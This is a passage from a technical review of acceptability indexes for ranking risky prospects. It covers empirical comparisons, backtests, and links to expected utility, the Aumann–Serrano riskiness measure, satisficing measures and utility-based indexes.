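Righi concludes that the two kinds of index produce the same evaluations because their averages are similar. The averages are similar for the mean-to-ES ratio and its median version, but other pairs differ widely (0.01 and 1.12, 1.14 and 0.03). Even two indexes with equal averages can rank the stocks in opposite orders, and Righi does not compare the rankings.

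Righi also finds that the coherent indexes change more between sub-periods, which suggests that the star-shaped ones are more robust. The kurtosis of the mean-to-ES ratio across stocks, which measures how much extreme scores stand out, went from 0.13 to 4.66 and then to −0.72 and −0.50, while that of the median version stayed between −0.41 and −0.28. The averages do not show this pattern, since the mean-to-ES ratio stayed at 0.02 while its median version moved between 0.03 and 0.05.

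### Different indexes, different winners

Hitaj and colleagues ranked 15 portfolios of 27 US stocks each, using daily prices from 2023. Portfolio 8 ranked first by GLR (0.65, against 0.58 for portfolio 10), while portfolio 10 ranked first by RAROC (0.088, against 0.080 for portfolio 8). Portfolios 8 and 10 had average returns of 22% and 24%, with a volatility of about 8% each. With one year of data, the standard error of each average is about 8 percentage points, so their order is uncertain on either index.

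A ranking metric based on high quantiles of the daily returns gave a very different order. Its top three included portfolios 1 and 11, which lost more than 20% over the year and scored 0 on both GLR and RAROC. The metric increases with large gains on good days and does not take losses into account.

Hitaj and colleagues also adapted the h-index, which scores researchers by their citations. A portfolio scores h if h of its assets have average returns at least h times a benchmark. They set the benchmark at the smallest positive average return of any asset in the portfolios, so adding an asset with a smaller positive average to one portfolio could raise the scores of all the other portfolios.

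The benchmark matters even more in their second application, to losses from weather and climate events in 29 European countries from 1980 to 2023. Each country's annual result is the average loss across all countries and years, minus its own loss. Hitaj and colleagues add up these results within four regions:

| Region | GLR | RAROC | High-quantile metric (€ million) | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
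| Northern | 3.11 | 0.40 | 4,837 | 6 |
| Eastern | 3.05 | 0.33 | 3,156 | 3 |
| Southern | 0 | 0 | 3,335 | 4 |
| Western | 0 | 0 | 2,559 | 3 |

They interpret the scores as resilience to climate risk. But the benchmark is in euros per country and is not adjusted for size. Iceland and Estonia have much less property to lose than Germany or France, so they would tend to beat the average even if they were no better protected. It would be better to compare losses relative to national income.

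Prospects A, B and C show how much a benchmark can decide. Each of them ranks first on GLR under one of these three benchmarks:

| Sure amount to beat | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 2.67 | 5.00 | 1.48 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 30 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.67 |

In a third application, Hitaj and colleagues chose the best mix of 14 stocks under each metric. The metrics led to clearly different portfolios, and those based on the h-index and its relatives tended to be more diversified. The paper gives the data period as February 2022 to February 2023, but its normality test statistics, which grow with the number of observations, imply about 1,070 daily returns, or roughly four years.

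### Do the chosen portfolios do better later?

The studies by Righi and by Hitaj and colleagues describe scores and choices within the same data. They show that the choice of index can change the ranking, but they do not show whether someone who follows an index does better afterwards.

Eberlein and Madan test this in their portfolio paper. Every five trading days from March 1997 to November 2008, they ranked stocks by average return over the past year and split the top 150 into three groups of 50 by rank. For each group, they used their search method to find the portfolio with the highest AIMINMAX and held it for five days, alongside a portfolio chosen to maximise the Sharpe ratio. Over the 591 periods, the AIMINMAX portfolios earned more in total than the Sharpe portfolios in all three groups.

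This evidence is favourable but has several weaknesses. The test covered only the 771 stocks that stayed among the 1,500 largest throughout, and no investor could have known in 1997 which stocks those would be. Eberlein and Madan chart total gains without a significance test, and they leave out trading costs even though the portfolios changed every week. The two strategies may also have carried different amounts of risk, and both lost heavily in late 2008. The test compares only one index with the Sharpe ratio, so it does not show which acceptability index works best.

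### Checking an estimate before using it

*Resampling* shows how much a ranking depends on the particular sample. The analyst draws n periods from the record with replacement, keeping the prospects' results for each period together, then recomputes the scores and repeats this a thousand times or more. The share of runs in which each prospect comes first is often more informative than the scores. If bad days cluster, the analyst should draw blocks of consecutive days.

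Resampling a record that contains no losses cannot produce one. If 60 independent outcomes include no loss, the probability of a loss could still be as high as 4.9% at 95% confidence. Suppose the record contains only A's three gains, in equal numbers. An unseen loss of 100 with a probability of 4.9% would reduce the GLR from infinity to about 18.5, and an unseen loss of 2,000 with the same probability would reduce it to 0. The analyst therefore has to make an explicit assumption about the worst plausible loss.

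Reporting the risk at several levels shows differences that the break-even point alone does not. C scores higher than A on the ES index, and at level 0.6 it passes with a margin of 12 while A just passes. But at level 1, C needs 30 in cash to pass and A needs 25, and at level 3, C needs 240 and A needs 100.

Comparing several indexes shows whether the choice of prospect depends on the index. Caporin and Lisi (2011) note that studies generally do this with rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. For the 15 portfolios of Hitaj and colleagues, the correlation between the h-index and the ratio of mean gain to mean loss is 0.98, so the h-index adds little to the ranking. The correlation between that ratio and the high-quantile metric is about −0.2. Even highly correlated indexes can disagree on the best portfolio, as portfolios 8 and 10 show.

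A reported score should also come with its benchmark and the period over which each return is measured. Daily returns usually give lower scores than monthly ones because gains and losses have less time to offset each other. Similarly, prospect A scores 0.60 on the ES index when played once and 0.85 when played twice.

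## Comparing the choice with expected utility and with one risk measure

Instead of using an acceptability index, a chooser could take the prospect with the least risk under a single coherent risk measure, or the one with the highest expected utility. Both of these older rules require the chooser to fix an attitude to risk before comparing prospects. An index does not, but its ranking violates principles that the older rules satisfy.

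### One coherent risk measure

If the risk measure is ES, the chooser has to pick a tail fraction, and the answer depends on it:

| Tail fraction | ES of A | ES of B | ES of C | Least risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100 | 20 | 240 | B |
| 50% | 25 | 20 | 30 | B |
| 58.3% | 7.1 | 11.4 | 0 | C |
| 75% | −16.7 | 0 | −40 | C |

B has the lowest ES at every fraction up to about 54%, and C has the lowest at every larger fraction. A never has the lowest ES, although it has the second-highest ES index.

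The ES index chooses C, as the minimum-ES rule does at 58.3%, where the lowest ES is zero. The two rules agree in this way for any index whose risk measures vary continuously with the level. Suppose X* attains the best score α*, which is positive and finite. X* passes every test below α*, and every feasible prospect fails every test above α*. By continuity, the risk of X* at α* is at most zero, and the risk of every feasible prospect there is at least zero. The lowest risk at level α* is therefore zero, and X* attains it. Any other feasible prospect with zero risk at that level also scores α*, so the two rules select the same prospects.

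If the risk measures don't vary continuously with the level, prospects that tie for the best score can differ in risk at that level. Kováčová and colleagues note that the sign of the lowest risk at the best level is unclear in general. For example, if an analyst uses ES at 75% for every level up to 1 and ES at 50% for every higher level, A, B and C all pass the test at 75% and fail it at 50%, so all three score 1. The lowest risk at level 1 is −40, and only C attains it.

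With a continuous family, choosing by the index amounts to minimising risk at a level that depends on the feasible set. The ES index in effect minimises ES at 58.3% if C is available, at 62.5% without C, and at 75% if B is the only prospect. Better options therefore make the test stricter, which is an odd way to describe anyone's caution. This does not harm the ranking, since the order of A and B never depends on whether C is available.

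The contrast is sharper when the chooser can also vary the size of the position, because the index is scale invariant. At 75%, ten units of C have an ES of −400 and a hundred units have −4,000, so minimising ES leads to unlimited positions. At 50%, all three prospects have positive risk, and the best choice is to take nothing. Minimising a single coherent measure is therefore useless on either side of the index's level, unless the chooser adds a budget or a required average gain.

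A fixed risk measure still has advantages. It gives an amount of cash, which a regulator or a clearing house needs and an index cannot provide. It also ranks a sure gain of 20 above a sure gain of 10, while a coherent index gives both an infinite score. Someone with a reason to use one particular level, such as a bank whose supervisor has set it, should minimise risk at that level or put a limit on that risk.

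### Loss aversion and the gain-loss ratio

Some indexes have a direct reading in terms of expected utility. By the test given earlier, X has a gain-loss ratio of at least x, for x > 0, exactly when

E[X − xX⁻] ≥ 0.

The left side is the expected utility of someone who values a gain at face value and a loss at 1 + x times face value. The factor 1 + x is the person's *loss aversion*. The greatest loss aversion at which someone would still accept the prospect is therefore GLR + 1, which is 3 for A, 2.5 for B and 2.25 for C.

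A person with a known loss aversion λ would instead compare E[X⁺] − λE[X⁻], which is 75 − 25λ for A, 25 − 10λ for B and 135 − 60λ for C:

| Loss aversion | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 37.5 | 10 | 45 | C |
| 2 | 25 | 5 | 15 | A |
| 2.75 | 6.25 | −2.5 | −30 | A |
| 4 | −25 | −15 | −105 | none |

This person prefers C if their loss aversion is below about 1.71, and A if it is between there and 3. GLR ranks A first in both cases, because anyone of this type who would accept B or C would also accept A. But the person with a loss aversion of 1.5 accepts all three and likes C best. The index finds the prospect that the widest range of people would accept, which may differ from the one a particular person likes most, which expected utility finds.

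Biagini and Pınar use the same family of utility functions to prove their duality formula. In a market where investors can scale any trade, the best expected utility under these functions is either zero or infinite. In the market with A and C′, for example, the best ratio of mean gain to mean loss was 5.4, so an investor with a loss aversion of 5 would want an unlimited position and one with a loss aversion of 6 would not trade. The index is the loss aversion at which the choice switches between these extremes, and neither extreme helps a real investor decide how much to buy.

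### Exponential utility and riskiness

Exponential utility, u(y) = −exp(−y/T), describes someone whose attitude to a given gamble does not change with wealth. The parameter T, the *risk tolerance*, is an amount of money. The certainty equivalents of the three prospects at three risk tolerances are as follows:

| Risk tolerance | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 | 8.8 | −105.8 | B |
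| 300 | 34.5 | 12.9 | 9.8 | A |
| 1,000 | 45.5 | 14.4 | 57.3 | C |

Each prospect is the best choice for someone. Aumann and Serrano (2006), in *An Economic Index of Riskiness*, asked whether one could nevertheless measure how risky a gamble is without referring to any particular person. For a gamble X that can lose money but gains on average, they define the riskiness R as the positive number that solves

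E[exp(−X/R)] = 1.

This is the risk tolerance at which someone with exponential utility is indifferent between taking the gamble and refusing it. Only one such number exists. As a = 1/R rises from zero, E[exp(−aX)] starts at 1, falls at first because the average gain is positive, and eventually rises without limit because X can be negative. The function is convex, so it returns to 1 only once.

The riskiness is about 96 for A, 36 for B and 264 for C, which matches the first row of the table. Someone with a risk tolerance of 100 narrowly accepts A, accepts B and rejects C. Someone with a tolerance of 300 finds all three acceptable but chooses A, even though B is less risky. Aumann and Serrano write that "Riskiness is not the opposite of desirability". In their view, riskiness belongs to the gamble, while desirability depends on the person.

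Their main axiom, *duality*, concerns two people, one of whom is more risk averse in the strong sense that the other accepts, at every level of wealth, any gamble that the more risk-averse person accepts at some level. If the more risk-averse person accepts a gamble, the less risk-averse person must accept any less risky gamble. Only R and its positive multiples satisfy both duality and the requirement that doubling a gamble doubles its riskiness.

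The reciprocal of R is an acceptability index, the same as the exponential index from the section on size apart from a factor of 100. It therefore ranks the prospects in the order B, A, C at their stated sizes. Size matters because risk tolerance is an amount of money. Two units of A have a riskiness of about 191, so the person who barely accepted one unit refuses two. Aumann and Serrano call it odd that the ratio of standard deviation to mean treats an even chance of winning $2 or losing $1 the same as that bet in millions. Their remark also applies to GLR, RAROC and every other scale-invariant index.

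#### When the chooser can vary the size

Much of the disagreement between the three risk tolerances comes from fixing the sizes. The certainty equivalent of λ units of X is

−T ln E[exp(−λX/T)],

and, apart from the factor T in front, it depends only on λ/T. Someone with three times the risk tolerance therefore takes three times as much of the same prospect and values it three times as highly. At T = 100 the best sizes are 0.52 units of A, 1.28 of B and 0.19 of C, with certainty equivalents of 13.2, 9.2 and 7.6. At every risk tolerance, then, a person who is free to choose the size picks A.

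The main argument for scale invariance is that it separates the choice of what to hold from the choice of how much, and the argument works here. But it depends on the form of the utility function, and not every index leads to the right direction. Someone with exponential utility who chooses C by the ES index and then picks the best size gives up more than 40% of the value available from A.

Wealth also affects the comparison. Schreiber (2013), in *Economic Indices of Absolute and Relative Riskiness*, applies the duality idea to people who invest all their wealth, so that returns multiply. If a security's price is s₀ and its later value is s₁, its relative riskiness is the R for which E[(s₁/s₀)^(−1/R)] = 1. Suppose A is the gain on a share that costs 500, and B the gain on a share that costs 100. One share of A has a riskiness of 96, and one share of B has a riskiness of 36. But the relative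 riskiness is 0.24 for A and 0.52 for B. B's is higher because, although both can lose a fifth of the investment, B does so half of the time and A only a quarter of the time.

### The independence axiom

The classical case for expected utility rests on the *independence axiom*. Under this axiom, someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a lottery between X and any third outcome to the same lottery with Y in place of X. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy this axiom and are complete, transitive and continuous maximises the expected value of some utility function.

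GLR breaks the axiom. It gives A a score of 2 and C a score of 1.25. A fair coin then decides between each prospect and a sure loss of 40. This is a lottery over prospects, unlike the blends in earlier sections, where the holder owned part of each prospect.

| | Average | Mean loss | GLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 25 | 2.00 |
| C | 75 | 60 | 1.25 |
| A or −40 | 5 | 32.5 | 0.15 |
| C or −40 | 17.5 | 50 | 0.35 |

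The common loss of 40 reverses the order of A and C under GLR, which ranks prospects by the loss aversion at which they become unacceptable. These limits are 3 for A and 2.25 for C, and the table of loss aversion shows that A is the better prospect in that range. Adding the sure loss lowers the limits to 1.15 and 1.35, where C is better. A person with a fixed loss aversion would rank the two lotteries in the same order as the two prospects.

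The reversal can cost money. Suppose someone faces this coin toss and will hold A if it falls heads. Before the toss, the index is higher with C, so the person pays 1 to exchange A for C. After heads, the index is higher with A, so the person pays another 1 to change back. They end up with A − 2 after heads and −41 after tails, instead of the A or −40 they would have had by doing nothing. Keeping to the original plan avoids the loss, but then the person no longer follows the index at each date.

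Defenders of expected utility consider this objection decisive, because they think a rational rule for choice can never lead someone to a worse result in every state. There are two replies.

One defence is that many people violate the independence axiom too. In Maurice Allais's example, people prefer a sure million to a gamble that pays five million with probability 10%, one million with probability 89% and nothing with probability 1%. When the 89% chance of a million is removed from both options, many switch to the gamble. *A Satisficing Alternative to Prospect Theory* (Brown, De Giorgi and Sim, 2009) presents a theory of choice by targets, closely related to acceptability indexes, that resolves this paradox. But describing how people choose does not show that they choose well, and it does not help the person who has paid twice for A.

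The better reply is that an index need not represent anyone's preferences. *Utility-Based Acceptability Indices* (Pitera and Rásonyi, 2023) reports that Cherny and Madan themselves concluded that scale invariance prevents an index from doing so. An index can still screen prospects for people whose tastes the analyst does not know. A trustee who learns that A has a GLR of 2 knows that every beneficiary with a loss aversion up to 3 would accept it. But this defence gives up the claim that the prospect with the highest score is the one to take. A person who knows their own utility function has no reason to use the index instead.

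### More than one probability measure

The maxmin model, which an earlier section related to scenario sets, weakens the independence axiom. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) begins with an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A person wins $100 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. People are indifferent between the colours in each urn, but prefer to bet on the known urn. No single probability for the unknown urn fits this pattern, because black and red cannot both have a probability below one half.

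The maxmin model explains the pattern by valuing each bet at its lowest expected utility. If the share of black balls could be anything from 40% to 60%, either bet on the unknown urn is worth only as much as a 40% chance of winning.

Gilboa and Schmeidler replace independence with *certainty-independence*, which applies only to mixtures with a constant outcome. They object that the full axiom ignores hedging. Holding half of a bet on black and half of a bet on red from the unknown urn removes all the uncertainty, so a mixture can be worth more than either part. They also assume *uncertainty aversion*, which says that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. With the usual assumptions about order, continuity and monotonicity, these two axioms hold exactly when a person maximises the lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of probability measures.

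If utility equals money, that lowest value is −ρ(X) for a coherent risk measure ρ, so preference axioms support minimising one coherent measure. An index does not satisfy the same axioms, because it can violate certainty-independence. Subtracting 40 from every payoff lowers the GLR of A from 2 to 0.29 and that of C from 1.25 to 0.50, so C now ranks above A. At a fixed tail fraction, the subtraction raises each ES by exactly 40 and leaves the order unchanged. The winner in the previous section changed with the benchmark for the same reason.

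The choice of scenarios can also reflect a preference for known odds, as Ellsberg's bets show. Suppose each bet costs 45, so that its net payoff is 55 or −45. With black and red equally likely in both urns, a law-invariant index gives all four bets the same score, which is 0.22 for GLR. Suppose instead that an index's scenarios at level x let the share of black balls in the unknown urn lie anywhere within x percentage points of 50%. A bet on the unknown urn then scores 5, because its average gain of 5 vanishes when the share moves by 5 points. A bet on the known urn scores infinity, even though it loses half of the time, because its average gain is 5 in every scenario. This index ranks known odds above unknown odds but does not penalize ordinary risk. Someone who dislikes both ordinary risk and unknown odds needs scenarios that stress both urns.

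Källblad traces how later theorists relaxed certainty-independence, first by adding a penalty for implausible scenarios, as convex risk measures do, and then by dropping it almost entirely. The criteria that remain are monotone and quasi-concave, and the acceptability index is one of them. An index that breaks independence is therefore not arbitrary, but it departs in an important way from most theories of preference, in which people care about the difference between one sure amount and another.

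### Sure gains, bad bets and size

A coherent index with no upper limit ranks a sure gain of one cent above A. Few people would make that choice, and the exponential chooser with a risk tolerance of 300 would pay up to 34.5 for A. The same problem arises whenever the feasible set contains a prospect that cannot lose, because all such prospects tie for first place. A sure loss of 1 and a sure loss of 1,000 also tie, both scoring 0, so an index cannot help someone choosing among bad options.

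The riskiness measure has the same difficulty in reverse. *Investment under Duality Risk Measure* (2014) extends it to prospects outside Aumann and Serrano's definition. It assigns a riskiness of zero to prospects that never lose, including doing nothing, and an infinite riskiness to all other prospects whose average is not positive. Replacing a weak inequality in the definition with a strict one would make the riskiness of doing nothing infinite.

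#### Changing the baseline

When every option loses money on average, changing the point of comparison is often enough to choose among them. Aumann and Serrano consider someone who can pay $100 to insure a rental car against a 0.1% chance of losing $20,000. Measured against present wealth, both insuring and declining lose money on average and score 0 on GLR. Measured against buying the insurance, declining gains $100 with probability 99.9% and loses $19,900 with probability 0.1%. Its average gain is $80 and its mean loss is $19.90, so its GLR is 4.0. Aumann and Serrano's working paper puts the riskiness of this gamble at about $2,750, but their formula gives about $7,490. Someone with exponential utility and a risk tolerance below $7,490 should buy the insurance.

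#### Targets

A theory of choice based on targets makes the baseline part of the definition. Brown and Sim (2009), in *Satisficing Measures for Analysis of Risky Positions*, take the idea from Herbert Simon, who argued that people look for an option that is good enough. The chooser names a target τ, and the measure scores X − τ, the amount by which the payoff exceeds the target. As Huang (2018), in *Data-driven satisficing measure and ranking*, restates the definition, a *satisficing measure* has four properties:

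- A prospect that always meets the target gets the highest score, which is either 1 or infinity.
- A prospect that always misses the target scores 0.
- A prospect that pays at least as much in every state scores at least as high.
- As an added sure gain shrinks to zero, the score returns to its original value.

The probability of meeting the target satisfies all four. With a target of 0, it is 75% for A and C and 50% for B. Brown and Sim show that satisficing measures, like acceptability indexes, correspond to classes of risk measures. Their definition of a satisficing measure requires neither quasi-concavity nor scale invariance, so they single out a class that rewards diversification. Measures in this class are easier to optimise and guarantee the expected result when the true distribution differs from the chooser's estimate.

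Brown and Sim's main practical argument is that people find it easier to name a target than a risk tolerance. This is plausible for a pension fund with known obligations or a manager judged against a market index. But the choice still depends heavily on the target, as it did on risk tolerance. With a target of −30, B succeeds for certain and A and C each succeed 75% of the time. With a target of 100, C succeeds 75% of the time, A 50% and B never. A chooser with no natural target therefore faces a difficult question about the target instead of one about risk tolerance.

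A target that rises with the level can give different sure gains different scores. *Efficiently Computing the Quasiconcave Envelope with Incomplete Information* (2020) describes a wider class, *aspirational measures*, in which a prospect's score is the highest level at which the risk of its gain minus that level's target is acceptable. Suppose the target at level x is 10x and the risk measure is the ES used in the ES index. A sure gain of 10 then scores 1 and a sure gain of 20 scores 2. A scores 0.52, B 0.27 and C 0.65, so a sure gain of 5, which scores 0.5, ranks below A and C, and a sure cent ranks below all three.

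The drawback is that the score again depends on the size of the position, as it does with a fixed benchmark. Two units of A score 0.56, so the chooser has to limit the size. The ranking metrics discussed earlier, which add a fixed charge at each level, work the same way.

#### A second criterion for size

A scale-invariant index can identify a direction but not a size, so someone who uses one must choose the size by another rule. Suppose GLR has selected A. If the chooser cannot afford to lose more than 60, the largest permissible size is 0.6 units, with an average gain of 30. A chooser with exponential utility and a risk tolerance of 100 would take 0.52 units. The loss limit requires only a budget for losses, while the utility calculation requires the risk tolerance that the index was supposed to make unnecessary.

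The chooser can also use a second criterion, such as the highest average or the highest worst payoff, to break ties among prospects that never lose. But the sure cent still ranks above A, because the second criterion applies only to ties. The minimum average gain suggested earlier avoids this by excluding trivial prospects first.

### Indexes built from a utility function

Pitera and Rásonyi bring the index closer to expected utility by starting from a single utility function U, which must be increasing, concave and bounded above. They define a family by scaling the payoff, U_γ(x) = U(γx), so that a higher γ means more aversion to risk. The risk measure at level γ is the negative of the certainty equivalent,

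μ_γ(X) = −U⁻¹(E[U(γX)]) / γ,

and the index is the highest γ at which μ_γ(X) ≤ 0. The construction requires that μ_γ(X) never falls as γ rises. Pitera and Rásonyi prove that this holds exactly when the risk aversion of U_γ, measured by −U_γ″/U_γ′, never falls with γ at any payoff. Exponential utility passes this condition, and the function −exp(e^(−x)) fails it, although it too is increasing, concave and bounded above.

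With exponential utility, the index is the reciprocal of Aumann and Serrano's riskiness, which is 0.0105 for A. For other utility functions, μ_γ does not fall one for one with added cash, but the index is still quasi-concave because it depends only on whether E[U(γX)] reaches U(0). Pitera and Rásonyi find that their indexes have all the properties that Cherny and Madan required or recommended, except scale invariance. They satisfy *inverse homogeneity* instead, α(λX) = α(X)/λ, as shown earlier for the exponential index.

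Inverse homogeneity alone does not tell anyone how much to take, since the smallest position always scores highest. Pitera and Rásonyi avoid this by applying the index to the growth of wealth relative to a benchmark. An investor starts with wealth 1, trades continuously until a fixed date T and must keep wealth positive. The aim is to maximise

α(ln V_T − ln G_T),

where V_T is final wealth and G_T is the final value of the benchmark.

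They prove that a best strategy exists if the losses the benchmark could cause have finite expected utility and some pricing measure has a factor Z for which E[U*(Z)] is finite, where U*(y) is the largest value of U(x) − xy over all x. They also prove that the best score is infinite only if some strategy is certain to match or beat the benchmark.

This result covers the Black–Scholes model, in which the best GLR was infinite because Z does not stay between two positive constants. With exponential utility, Pitera and Rásonyi's condition only requires E[Z ln Z] to be finite, and this expectation equals π²T/2 in the Black–Scholes model. As in Källblad's existence theorem, huge gains in rare states add little to expected utility.

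The earlier example had a ratio π of 0.5 and an interest rate of zero. Let the stock have a volatility of 25%, which makes its expected return 12.5% a year, and let the benchmark grow at a constant rate. With exponential utility, maximising the index then amounts to a standard portfolio problem, and the best strategy keeps a constant share of wealth in the stock:

| Benchmark growth per year | Best share in the stock | Best score |
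|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | infinite |
| 5% | 80% | 1.50 |
| 10% | 160% (with borrowing) | 0.25 |
| 12.5% or more | – | 0 |

The benchmark determines the position size, so the investor does not have to state a risk tolerance. A score of 1.50 means that someone with a constant relative risk aversion of 2.5 would be indifferent between the best strategy and the benchmark. As with a single target, an ambitious benchmark leads to a large and fragile position, and the method includes no check for an unreasonable benchmark.

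The choice of utility function matters more as the horizon grows. If growth in each period is independent and normally distributed with mean m and variance σ², and the benchmark grows by g per period, the exponential index is 2(m − g)/σ² at every horizon. Pitera and Rásonyi show that if the utility function treats losses linearly, the score grows without limit as the horizon lengthens whenever m exceeds g. Over a long enough period, every strategy with higher average growth than the benchmark therefore gets a nearly perfect score.
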